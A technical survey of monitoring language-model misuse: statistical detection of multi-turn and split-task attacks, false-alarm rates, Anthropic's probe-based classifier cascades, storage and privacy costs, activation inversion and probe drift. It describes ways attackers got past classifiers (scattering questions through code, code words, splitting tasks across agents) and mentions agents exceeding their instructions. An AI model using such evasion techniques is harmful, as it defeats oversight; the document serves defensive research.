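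On XGuard-Train, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, the system caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% of attacks but flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. Using CUSUM to accumulate evidence therefore reduced detection somewhat and delayed alarms slightly, but it eliminated over two fifths of false alarms.

The conversations averaged about five turns. GPT-4o wrote the harmless ones on the same topics as the attacks, which made them harder to tell apart, but the researchers replaced any that safety classifiers flagged. That probably removed some of the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms. Extending the method to whole accounts would require a higher baseline, because if the baseline equals the average for harmless conversations, the total has no tendency to fall over time and random variation will eventually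 set off an alarm.

### Honest customers who trigger the probe often

So far, we have assumed that every honest account has the same 2% flag rate. But a security firm that tests its clients' systems might trigger a cyberattack probe on 10% of its legitimate queries. Its flags would then look exactly like a campaign's, and more data would increase the monitor's confidence in the false accusation.

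Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to such a customer, so these customers outnumber hostile accounts ten to one. The table shows how much including them changes the provider's conclusion.

| Flags | Likelihood ratio, campaign against ordinary | Probability of hostility, ignoring such customers | Probability of hostility, including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 50 | 68 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 in 100 | 4,600 | 31% | 7.6% |
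| 20 in 200 | 21 million | 99.95% | 9.1% |
| 40 in 400 | 440 trillion | nearly 100% | 9.1% |

The last column cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. The flags show that the account isn't ordinary, but they don't help distinguish a security firm from an attacker.

Errors can also cluster within an account whose overall flag rate is normal. A programmer might submit the same file ten times while fixing a bug, and the probe might flag it each time. If the account also has 90 unflagged exchanges, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 4,600. Counting the file only once lowers the ratio to about 0.002, which is evidence of innocence. The provider can easily remove exact duplicates but not reworded ones.

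The false alarm limit can hold even when errors aren't independent. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, it requires that the chance of a flag on an honest account's next exchange never exceed the assumed rate, whatever has happened before. The security firm's chance of a flag is always above that rate, and the programmer's is above it for an afternoon.

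A provider can reduce false alarms by comparing each account with similar customers. If security firms normally trigger the probe on 10% of exchanges, the provider can use that rate as their baseline instead of 2%, and 20 flags in 200 exchanges would be normal. However, an attacker who passes as a security firm would be judged against the same higher baseline.

The comparison also has to cover unusual honest behaviour. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a trap for people copying a language model, tested four kinds of honest heavy user. The most suspicious was a student preparing for an exam by asking rapid questions about definitions. None of the four triggered a false alarm at the threshold of 0.6, but the student's 95th-percentile score was 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged at least 5% of that student's scores.

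Verified access, as in Anthropic's programme for security professionals, adds information that the flags lack. If nine tenths of the honest security firms in the example were verified, the unverified ones would be only as common as hostile accounts, and the highest possible probability that an unverified account is hostile would rise from 9% to 50%. This assumes that no attacker gets verified. The provider would still have to watch verified accounts in case someone stole one.

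### Ten real cases among 5,000 flags

A provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reports for Constitutional Classifiers++, would get 5,000 flags a day. If ten of the 10 million exchanges are harmful and the monitor catches all ten, its *precision*, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 0.2%.

In general, if a share π of cases is harmful, the monitor detects a share D of them, and its false positive rate is f, then

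precision = π · D / [π · D + (1 − π) · f]

Researchers often test detectors on data with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, which makes precision look high. The table applies the formula to three text or activation monitors that judge whole conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the monitor in the last row on split tasks. *Peak + Accumulation* took its harmless conversations from WildChat, so its false positive rate is probably the most realistic.

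| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision if half are attacks | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation*, text patterns | 90.8% | 1.2% | 99% | 0.75% |
| *SafeDream*, activations | 88.7% | 7.9% | 92% | 0.11% |
| Pramod and colleagues, language model reading the conversation so far | 95.6% | up to 10% | about 91% | about 0.1% |

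The second stage of a cascade can raise precision substantially. If it kept all ten harmful exchanges and dismissed 99% of the false flags, about 60 flags would remain and precision would rise to 17%. It would help less with hard negatives, which both stages can misclassify.

### False alarms per exchange, per account and per week

A false positive rate means little without its unit. At 0.05% per exchange, an honest account that sends 20 exchanges a day has a 6.8% chance of at least one false flag in a week and a 97% chance in a year, if errors are independent. Real errors cluster, so fewer accounts would be flagged, but each of them would be flagged many times.

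A monitor might instead test each account once a week with a false positive rate of 1%. With a million honest accounts, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a week. Each account would have a 41% chance of a false alarm over a year, again assuming independence. Khilar's 1.9% is a weekly rate for the whole population, or about one false alarm a year, but each of those alarms would put a whole group of accounts under suspicion.

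Repeated testing produces too many false alarms when the provider uses a threshold designed for a single test. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this for systems that monitor automated graders of language models for changes in behaviour. A common test, repeated over a moving window of recent results, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A sequential test designed for continuous checking, like Wald's, kept the rate at about 3%.

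If the number of checks is fixed, the provider can divide the false alarm rate it will accept among them. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people rate models' answers to scientific questions, does this to find users with abnormal voting patterns. It checks each user at five points and allows a false alarm rate of α/5 at each, so the total for each user can't exceed α. A provider that checks accounts weekly for a year would have to use α/52 for each check, which makes weak campaigns harder to detect.

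Another approach is to measure false alarms over a whole sequence from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any step. They run the monitor on n safe sequences and choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(number flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false alarm rate. With 999 sequences and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag nine. A limit of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 sequences with no flags at all. If each sequence is one account's week, the result is a false alarm rate per account per week, with no need to assume that exchanges are independent.

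This guarantee holds on average across accounts like those used to set the threshold. A monitor could meet a 1% limit on false alarms overall and still flag the same security firm every week. New products and customers can also change the traffic, and the provider would then have to set the threshold again.

Schirmer and colleagues compared their single-threshold method with *E-valuator* (2025), which learns the distribution of scores at each step and runs a sequential likelihood-ratio test. The single threshold raised alarms earlier. Neither method consistently caught more failures, and the quality of the underlying scores mattered more than the choice of method. For conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, the scores came from a general-purpose text classifier, and every monitor caught less than 80% of the unsafe ones.

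### Tests on split tasks

Accumulating evidence across queries is hardest when each part of a task looks harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse, then had a weaker model split them into harmless-looking parts. For comparison, they also split questions on the same subjects that models do answer. Llama Guard, a text classifier for unsafe content, could barely distinguish individual parts of the refused questions from parts of the answered ones, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on examples of these parts raised the AUROC to 0.76.

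The researchers then simulated users with 10 to 400 queries each. A monitor that examines only recent queries is easy to defeat, because the attacker can send harmless queries until the suspicious ones are no longer recent. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious queries, however old, and a language model judges them together. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the judging model can connect the queries. Precision still fell when attackers mixed in more harmless queries.

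The same study also plotted Llama-3-8B's activations on a two-dimensional map. Jailbreaks mostly landed near questions the model refused, but the parts of split tasks landed near those it answered willingly, and splitting a task further made the parts look more harmless. This suggests that activations from a single part may contain little evidence of the whole task, though the plot isn't a detection test because such maps distort distances.

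Pramod and colleagues tested both whether and when monitors raise an alarm. They used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from a 2025 study of sequential monitors by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues. Each task was typically split into seven requests. Gemma 4, an open model, wrote the assistant's replies and simulated its tools. A monitor that judged only the current message caught 78% of harmful tasks at a false positive rate of up to 10%. One that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

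However, only 17% of that second monitor's first alarms on harmful tasks came between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. Most of the rest came too early, often on preparatory steps. Asking the monitor to judge the assistant's actions instead of the conversation's content raised the share to 43%. An early alarm may be useful to a provider that only wants to investigate an account, but a provider that blocks requests would interrupt the user before anything harmful has happened.

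Pramod and colleagues also created versions in which the assistant refused at its first opportunity to do harm. On most models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28–48% of these, which the researchers count as false alarms because the assistant did nothing harmful. Some of these flags would probably be correct for a campaign monitor, which is meant to detect repeated refusals. Published false positive rates therefore depend on whether the researchers want to detect harmful actions or hostile intent.

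These monitors work only when the parts can be linked to one conversation or user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works across accounts. A language model gives each request a suspicion score, and text embeddings are used to group similar requests. When the highest scores in a group total more than a threshold, the language model judges the collected requests together. For the test, the researchers had one model split cybersecurity exercises among several AI agents, none of which had the full task, then hid the agents' conversations among ordinary ones.

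With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of campaigns and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while the monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55%.

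A false-positive rate of 1.47% is high for a provider. In the researchers' example of the larger setting, there are 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so about 400 harmless users would have a request refused. Even if the system flagged every harmful conversation, only about 40% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. Real campaigns are likely to be much rarer than one conversation in 100, which would lower that share further.

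In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful tasks split across requests without using account information. They trained a text encoder to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even if the parts had different subjects. This could also group honest questions on related topics with them, so an untrained copy of the encoder checks ordinary similarity and suppresses some of the alarms. The system detected over 76% of harmful tasks and flagged under 0.2% of harmless requests. At 10 million requests a day, there could still be almost 20,000 false flags daily, and an honest user who sent 100 requests could have up to an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

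### What remains after human review

Human reviewers can investigate flags that no automatic test can settle, but only if there are few enough of them. At ten minutes each, 5,000 flags a day would take about 830 hours, or more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. The provider would have to rank cases by combined evidence and review only the strongest. That ranking also depends on realistic estimates of how often honest customers are flagged.

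Few companies publish how many flags survive review. Snowflake, a data company, has done so for a text-based detector that looks for cyber misuse of AI agents. It ran the detector on its own internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Result of review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Snowflake reports a confirmed share of 3.4%, which would rise to 8% if every possible and unresolved case turned out to be real. These are the vendor's own figures, and it warns that they don't represent accuracy in production. It doesn't give the number of sessions screened, so neither the false positive rate nor the number of missed cases is known. The confirmed cases also include agents that exceeded their instructions without any hostile user. No provider appears to have published a comparable figure for an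 activation monitor.

Most of the false flags came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake's reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions and their effects, and evidence of authorisation. The company found that the detector's confidence was a poor substitute for this context. The reviewers could look for proof of authorisation inside their own company, but a provider with outside customers would often have to ask the customer for it.

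## What the monitoring costs in computing, storage and privacy

Scoring an exchange takes very little extra computing, because the model has already computed the activations. Keeping a record of the exchange takes more resources, since the provider needs space to store it and computing time to search it. The record may also allow someone to recover what the customer wrote.

### What a probe adds to the cost of an answer

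A linear probe does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each number it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each:

2 · 46 · 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many as the probe.

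Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version used one language model to check the prompt and another to check the answer. It added about 23% to the compute needed to run the guarded model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers found they could get past it by scattering a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that its answer looked harmless to the answer classifier, which didn't receive the prompt.

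Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate prompt and answer checkers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and answer together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computing than the two checkers combined.

They then built a cascade. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier that cost three times as much to run. This reduced the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4, though much of the saving came from newer classifiers and faster software. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

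1/3 + 0.1 · 1 ≈ 0.43

About 77% of that pays for the small classifier, because it runs on all traffic. The final system replaces it with a probe on the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the first cascade and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The probe uses too little compute to affect these figures. The first cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the two-classifier system, so running the cascade's larger classifier on all traffic would have used about 27.8 / 0.43, or 64%. Running such a classifier on 5.5% of traffic uses 3.5%, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues report for the whole final system.

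### How Anthropic trained the probe

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the opening towards 50%.

The researchers dealt with this by averaging the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens to get z̄(t), then weighting the training penalty at each position by

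w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(i))

A position with z̄ = 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with z̄ = −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer incurs a large penalty. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

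The researchers tested an earlier version of the probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

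### Whether the saving weakened the defence

Anthropic tested each system by offering people bounties of up to $35,000 to attack it. Participants tried to find one technique that would get the guarded model to answer all eight forbidden questions. Language models graded each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A technique that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

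| System | Cost relative to two classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

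Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, and nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions.

Nothing in these results suggests that the saving weakened the defence, but they include too few successes to show that the final system is stronger than the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, a system with that rate would produce one or none 48% of the time. A system 2.7 times as vulnerable would still have a 5% chance of doing this well.

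Anthropic also changed the tests for both cascades, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants sample questions with grading checklists, which improved their submissions. No participant broke the first cascade on all eight questions either, but experts outside the bounty programme did so with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some participants might have been using their free access for other purposes, so the researchers counted only attempts by users with a refusal rate above 5%, a hundred times the 0.05% rate for ordinary traffic. This filter is a simple form of stateful detection, but the study didn't test whether it works on attackers who try to hide.

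### Keeping the baselines apart

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This figure and the 2025 system's 23% are both percentages of the compute used to run the guarded model, while the 3.5% in the table is a percentage of the two-classifier system's compute. Taking 3.5% of 23% gives 0.8%, which only approximately matches Anthropic's figure because the guarded models differ.

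Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But its rebuilt version of the two-classifier system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement came before the probe. The final system also refused more traffic than the exchange classifier or the first cascade. These comparisons are uncertain because the rates come from different periods. Anthropic measured the final system in December 2025 by running it on live traffic without acting on its results.

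*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares individual monitors. Each monitor was trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and tested on about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of which came from human attackers. The figures below give computing use as a share of the guarded model's. Those marked "illustrative" are placeholders, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

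| Monitor | Added computing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | 25% | best of the smaller separate classifiers |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) | about equal to the large classifier |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, exponential moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
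| Probe, mean | 0.1% (illustrative) | worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

For a cascade, the study calculates the cost as

C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive monitors and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the expensive one. If a probe costing 0.1% passes 5% of traffic to a classifier as large as the guarded model, the total is 5.1%. Almost all of this is the classifier, so reducing f saves far more than making the probe cheaper.

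This study covered only prompts, and nobody had attacked these monitors directly, so its results are weaker evidence of robustness than the bounty tests. But they show why a provider would put a probe first in a cascade.

### How much space a record takes

Suppose a model produces a vector of 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and the provider stores each number in two bytes. Each vector takes about 16 KB, so storing one layer's activations takes about 16 MB for an exchange of 1,000 tokens and 16 TB for a million such exchanges. If the provider averages the vectors from each exchange into one, the million exchanges take about 16 GB.

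The table applies this to a provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day and keeps records for 30 days, assuming an 80-layer model and about four bytes of text per token.

| What the provider keeps | Per exchange | Per million exchanges | 30 days of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token's activation, all layers | 1.3 GB | 1.3 PB | 393 PB |
| Every token's activation, one layer | 16 MB | 16 TB | 4.9 PB |
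| One averaged vector | 16 KB | 16 GB | 4.9 TB |
| The text itself | 4 KB | 4 GB | 1.2 TB |
| 23 scores, as in GAVEL | 46 bytes | 46 MB | 14 GB |

A large company can practically store one averaged vector per exchange, but probably not every activation from every layer. The averaged vector is four times the size of the text it came from.

Averaging discards token order and dilutes short passages, as in a mean-pooled probe. It also prevents the provider from later applying a new probe to each token, so any method that relies on the highest-scoring passage has to run before the averaging. A better record might contain one vector for the prompt, one for the answer and one for the ten tokens with the highest probe score, which would take 48 KB.

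The provider can save space with a *random projection*, which multiplies each vector by a fixed table of random numbers to get a shorter one. Distances between the shorter vectors are close to the original distances, with a typical relative error of about

1 / √(2m)

for vectors of m numbers. With m = 256, the error is about 4% and each record shrinks to 512 bytes. The 30-day store then takes 154 GB instead of 4.9 TB.

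A provider could also store only the text and rerun the model on it when an investigator needs the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did something similar while developing probes, and found that moving activations out of the chip's fast memory took far longer than recomputing them. A full rerun would be too slow for checking every new query against millions of old ones, but it would suit an investigation of a few hundred accounts.

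Keeping the text also helps when the provider replaces its model, because activations from two differently trained models aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* lists versions of its Fable model designated in June, August and November 2026. If each version has new weights, the provider would have to recompute its stored activations from the text every ten to twelve weeks to compare them with new ones. Text embeddings from a separate model stay comparable when the provider replaces its main model.

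### The cost of searching

The estimates below use the same 30-day store of 300 million vectors and a million accounts. For comparison, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 trillion operations to process an exchange of 1,000 tokens.

| Task | Operations | How often | Relative to one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer probe | 16 million | every exchange | 0.00001% |
| Comparison with every stored vector | 4.9 trillion | every exchange | 3.5% |
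| Comparison within similar groups only | 2.8 billion | every exchange | 0.002% |
| Test of all pairs of accounts | 600 trillion | weekly | about four exchanges |
| Search for one unusual group | 240 billion | weekly | 0.2% |

Comparing each query with the whole store would take several times as much computation as Anthropic's final classifier system. An index avoids most of this work. For example, the provider could sort the 300 million vectors into 20,000 groups of similar ones and store the centre of each group. The monitor would compare a new query with the 20,000 centres, then with the 150,000 vectors in the ten nearest groups. This reduces the number of comparisons from 300 million to 170,000 but misses some neighbours in other groups. Hashing queries takes even less computation but finds only near-copies.

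A million accounts form 500 billion pairs, but comparing them takes little computing if the provider first reduces each account to a short summary. The table assumes 600 numbers per account, as in Khilar's method. Errors are a bigger problem than computing. If the test wrongly linked one pair in a million, the provider would have 500,000 false links to sort out.

A search for one unusual group doesn't need to examine pairs one by one. Let Y be the table of account summaries, with one row per account. To find the top eigenvector, the computer starts with arbitrary weights w for the accounts and repeatedly calculates

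w ← Y · (Yᵀ · w)

and rescales the result. Each round first combines all the summaries using the current weights, then measures how well each account matches the combination. With A accounts and r numbers per summary, a round takes about 4 · A · r operations, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of accounts rather than its square. The table assumes 100 rounds.

The weekly test takes the least computing, but it is also the slowest to detect a campaign. The July campaign against OpenAI lasted two days, so a weekly test would probably have found it only after it ended. Daily tests could find a campaign sooner, but each would have fewer queries per account to compare.

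These figures count only arithmetic. A fast search also needs its vectors in fast memory, and moving data can take longer than the arithmetic. This favours short vectors even where the operation counts seem acceptable.

### Delay and engineering work

A probe on the prompt adds almost no delay because it runs alongside the model. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a separate classifier checking an answer is at least one model step behind, while a probe can score the answer as the model writes it. A cascade delays the exchanges it passes to the larger classifier, about one in 18 in Anthropic's final system.

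Comparing a query with earlier ones adds delay only if the provider wants to block an exchange based on the result. If the provider wants to find accounts for review, it can run the comparison after the user has received the answer.

Monitoring is harder to engineer than one would expect from the arithmetic alone. A large model runs on several chips and processes many customers' requests together, so the software has to match each activation to the right account. A group of chips producing 10,000 tokens a second would generate about 160 MB of activations a second at a single layer. Computing the score or average on the chip and exporting only the result avoids most of the data transfer.

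*Prompt caching* also complicates monitoring. When many requests begin with the same text, providers save part of the computation for that text and reuse it. The model doesn't recompute the activations for the shared text, so the monitor has to save its running average or score along with the cache. A mistake here could leave part of a conversation unmonitored. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in their own tests that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

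### Recovering text from stored vectors

Research on *inversion*, the recovery of text from the numbers a model computed for it, gives strong reasons not to treat stored vectors as anonymous, even though a list of 8,192 numbers looks meaningless.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced vec2text, a method for recovering text from its embedding. A trained model first guesses the text. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess, and a second trained model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. After several rounds, the best version recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. The method also recovered full names from clinical notes. The researchers concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as raw data.

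Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to newer commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used 800 texts of 60–80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five corrections. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. Many health questions share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. Training the attack's two models took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, so a small group could carry out the attack. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require training a model for each type of embedding, but it aims to recover the main meaning rather than every word.

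The activations of individual tokens are even more revealing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, no two prompts give a language model the same set of internal states. Its method recovers the prompt exactly from those states. Because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, an attacker can work from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model reproduces the stored activation.

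Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a related attack on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with a standard search and 97.5% with a longer one. The attacker could tell which recoveries had failed, because a wrong token left a measurable mismatch. In a direct comparison, the 2025 method recovered all 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token. At that speed, a 1,000-token exchange would take about 11 minutes, though a larger model would need more computing.

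Activations from a middle layer can also reveal the input. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that recovers some of the input just by passing activations from any layer to the part of the model that normally chooses the next token. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports inversion on models with up to 70 billion parameters and inputs of up to 4,112 tokens. It also identifies run-time monitoring as one way activations could reach an untrusted party.

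These experiments used either purpose-built embeddings or activations for every token. An averaged activation from a large language model is neither, so the risk of someone recovering text from it is uncertain. Averaging loses word order, but vec2text can invert some embedding models that also average over tokens, including GTR-base. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers also has enough capacity, since it holds about 131,000 bits and 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 need at most about 17,000. Long exchanges are probably much harder to recover from one vector than short questions, but a provider would have to test this on its own vectors before relying on it.

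Activations have one advantage over public embeddings. Anyone can send text to a commercial embedding service and collect pairs of texts and vectors for training an attack, but an outsider who steals only a provider's activation store can't collect such pairs, because the provider doesn't return activations to customers. An employee with access to the model could, and so could a thief who also stole the weights.

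A provider could add a further barrier by multiplying every vector by a secret rotation Q. Rotations preserve distances,

‖Qv − Qu‖ = ‖v − u‖

so the search for similar queries works as before, while an attack trained on ordinary activations fails. The protection ends if the thief obtains Q, or can match about 8,192 stored vectors with their original activations and solve for it. Adding random noise doesn't depend on a secret in this way, but it blurs the distances that the monitor needs.

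### Retention limits

Since vectors can reveal text, a provider that deletes a prompt but keeps its vector may still hold the prompt's text. This matters because the major providers' retention rules cover prompts and answers.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers that previously had *zero data retention*, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company needs the data to find attacks that span many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Staff can't read retained conversations by default, but a few approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system logs every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged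 it or the law requires the company to keep it. The policy doesn't mention activations.

A 30-day limit restricts what a monitor can find. At the Moonshot relay's rate of six exchanges a day, the sequential test in the previous section needed almost four weeks of evidence, even on favourable assumptions. For an account sending three a day, it would need almost eight. But the test needs only the running total from old exchanges, a single number per account, which the provider could keep for longer with much less risk to privacy. A reviewer who wants to know why the total is high, however, will find most of the evidence gone.

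Stored scores can be sensitive too. A high score for suicidal thoughts or illegal drugs reveals something about a person, even though a two-byte score is too small to encode their conversation.

### Customers who don't allow retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data. In a risk report quoted in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic predicted that its 30-day data retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies did object. Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until a new system is ready. Willing's title overstates this change, because 30-day retention is still the default.

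That system lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, without human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing, reading, writing and moving the data out, so the size of each record affects what the customer pays.

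OpenAI previewed a similar system in August, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers can keep the content on their own infrastructure, and OpenAI is developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share evidence to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* says OpenAI gave few details, including about how it will handle false positives. A provider that can't read the flagged exchanges depends on the customer to identify false alarms.

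### Comparing one customer's data with another's

Both systems can in principle examine a customer's whole history. A campaign spread over many customers is harder to detect, because the monitor must combine information that each customer wants kept separate. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but doesn't say whether its system compares different customers' records. Cloud platforms divide the data further, because Anthropic's retention policy leaves retained data with Amazon or Google when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

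One compromise is to compute a short summary inside each customer's storage and send only that to the provider. Khilar's topic fingerprints could be used as the summary, since each one combines all of an account's queries for a week. If an account sent only one query that week, however, the fingerprint would describe that query alone, so the provider should require a minimum number of queries. Even a fingerprint of thousands of queries could reveal that a drug company had started working on a particular disease.

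The provider can also limit who gets zero retention. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to eligible customers, which should exclude most newly created fraudulent accounts but doesn't exclude someone using an eligible customer's stolen key.

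## How the monitoring fails

A probe that works well when the provider installs it may work badly a month later because the provider has updated the model or attackers have learned to avoid detection. Monitoring may also be weak from the start, either because the probe has learned to recognise a subject rather than a harmful purpose or because part of the campaign is running on another company's model.

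### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. *Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on new examples, changes the model's activations for the same text. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations.

The probes mostly survived *quantization*, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs fewer computing resources. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8–3.3% of tests, depending on the type of quantization. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43–54% of tests. Probes for personal information were the most fragile.

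The information was usually still in the activations. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair needs no labelled examples. The provider runs the same texts through both models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ into an estimate of the old one, x:

A · x′ ≈ x

The old probe then scores A · x′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70.

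The position a probe reads may also affect how well it works after the model is trained further. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes transferred between base models and their further-trained versions with little loss when they read the tokens of a text, but only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, so probes that average over the whole prompt may last longer.

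### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't change when an update adds the same amount to every score, even though more harmless texts then cross the threshold. If harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15%.

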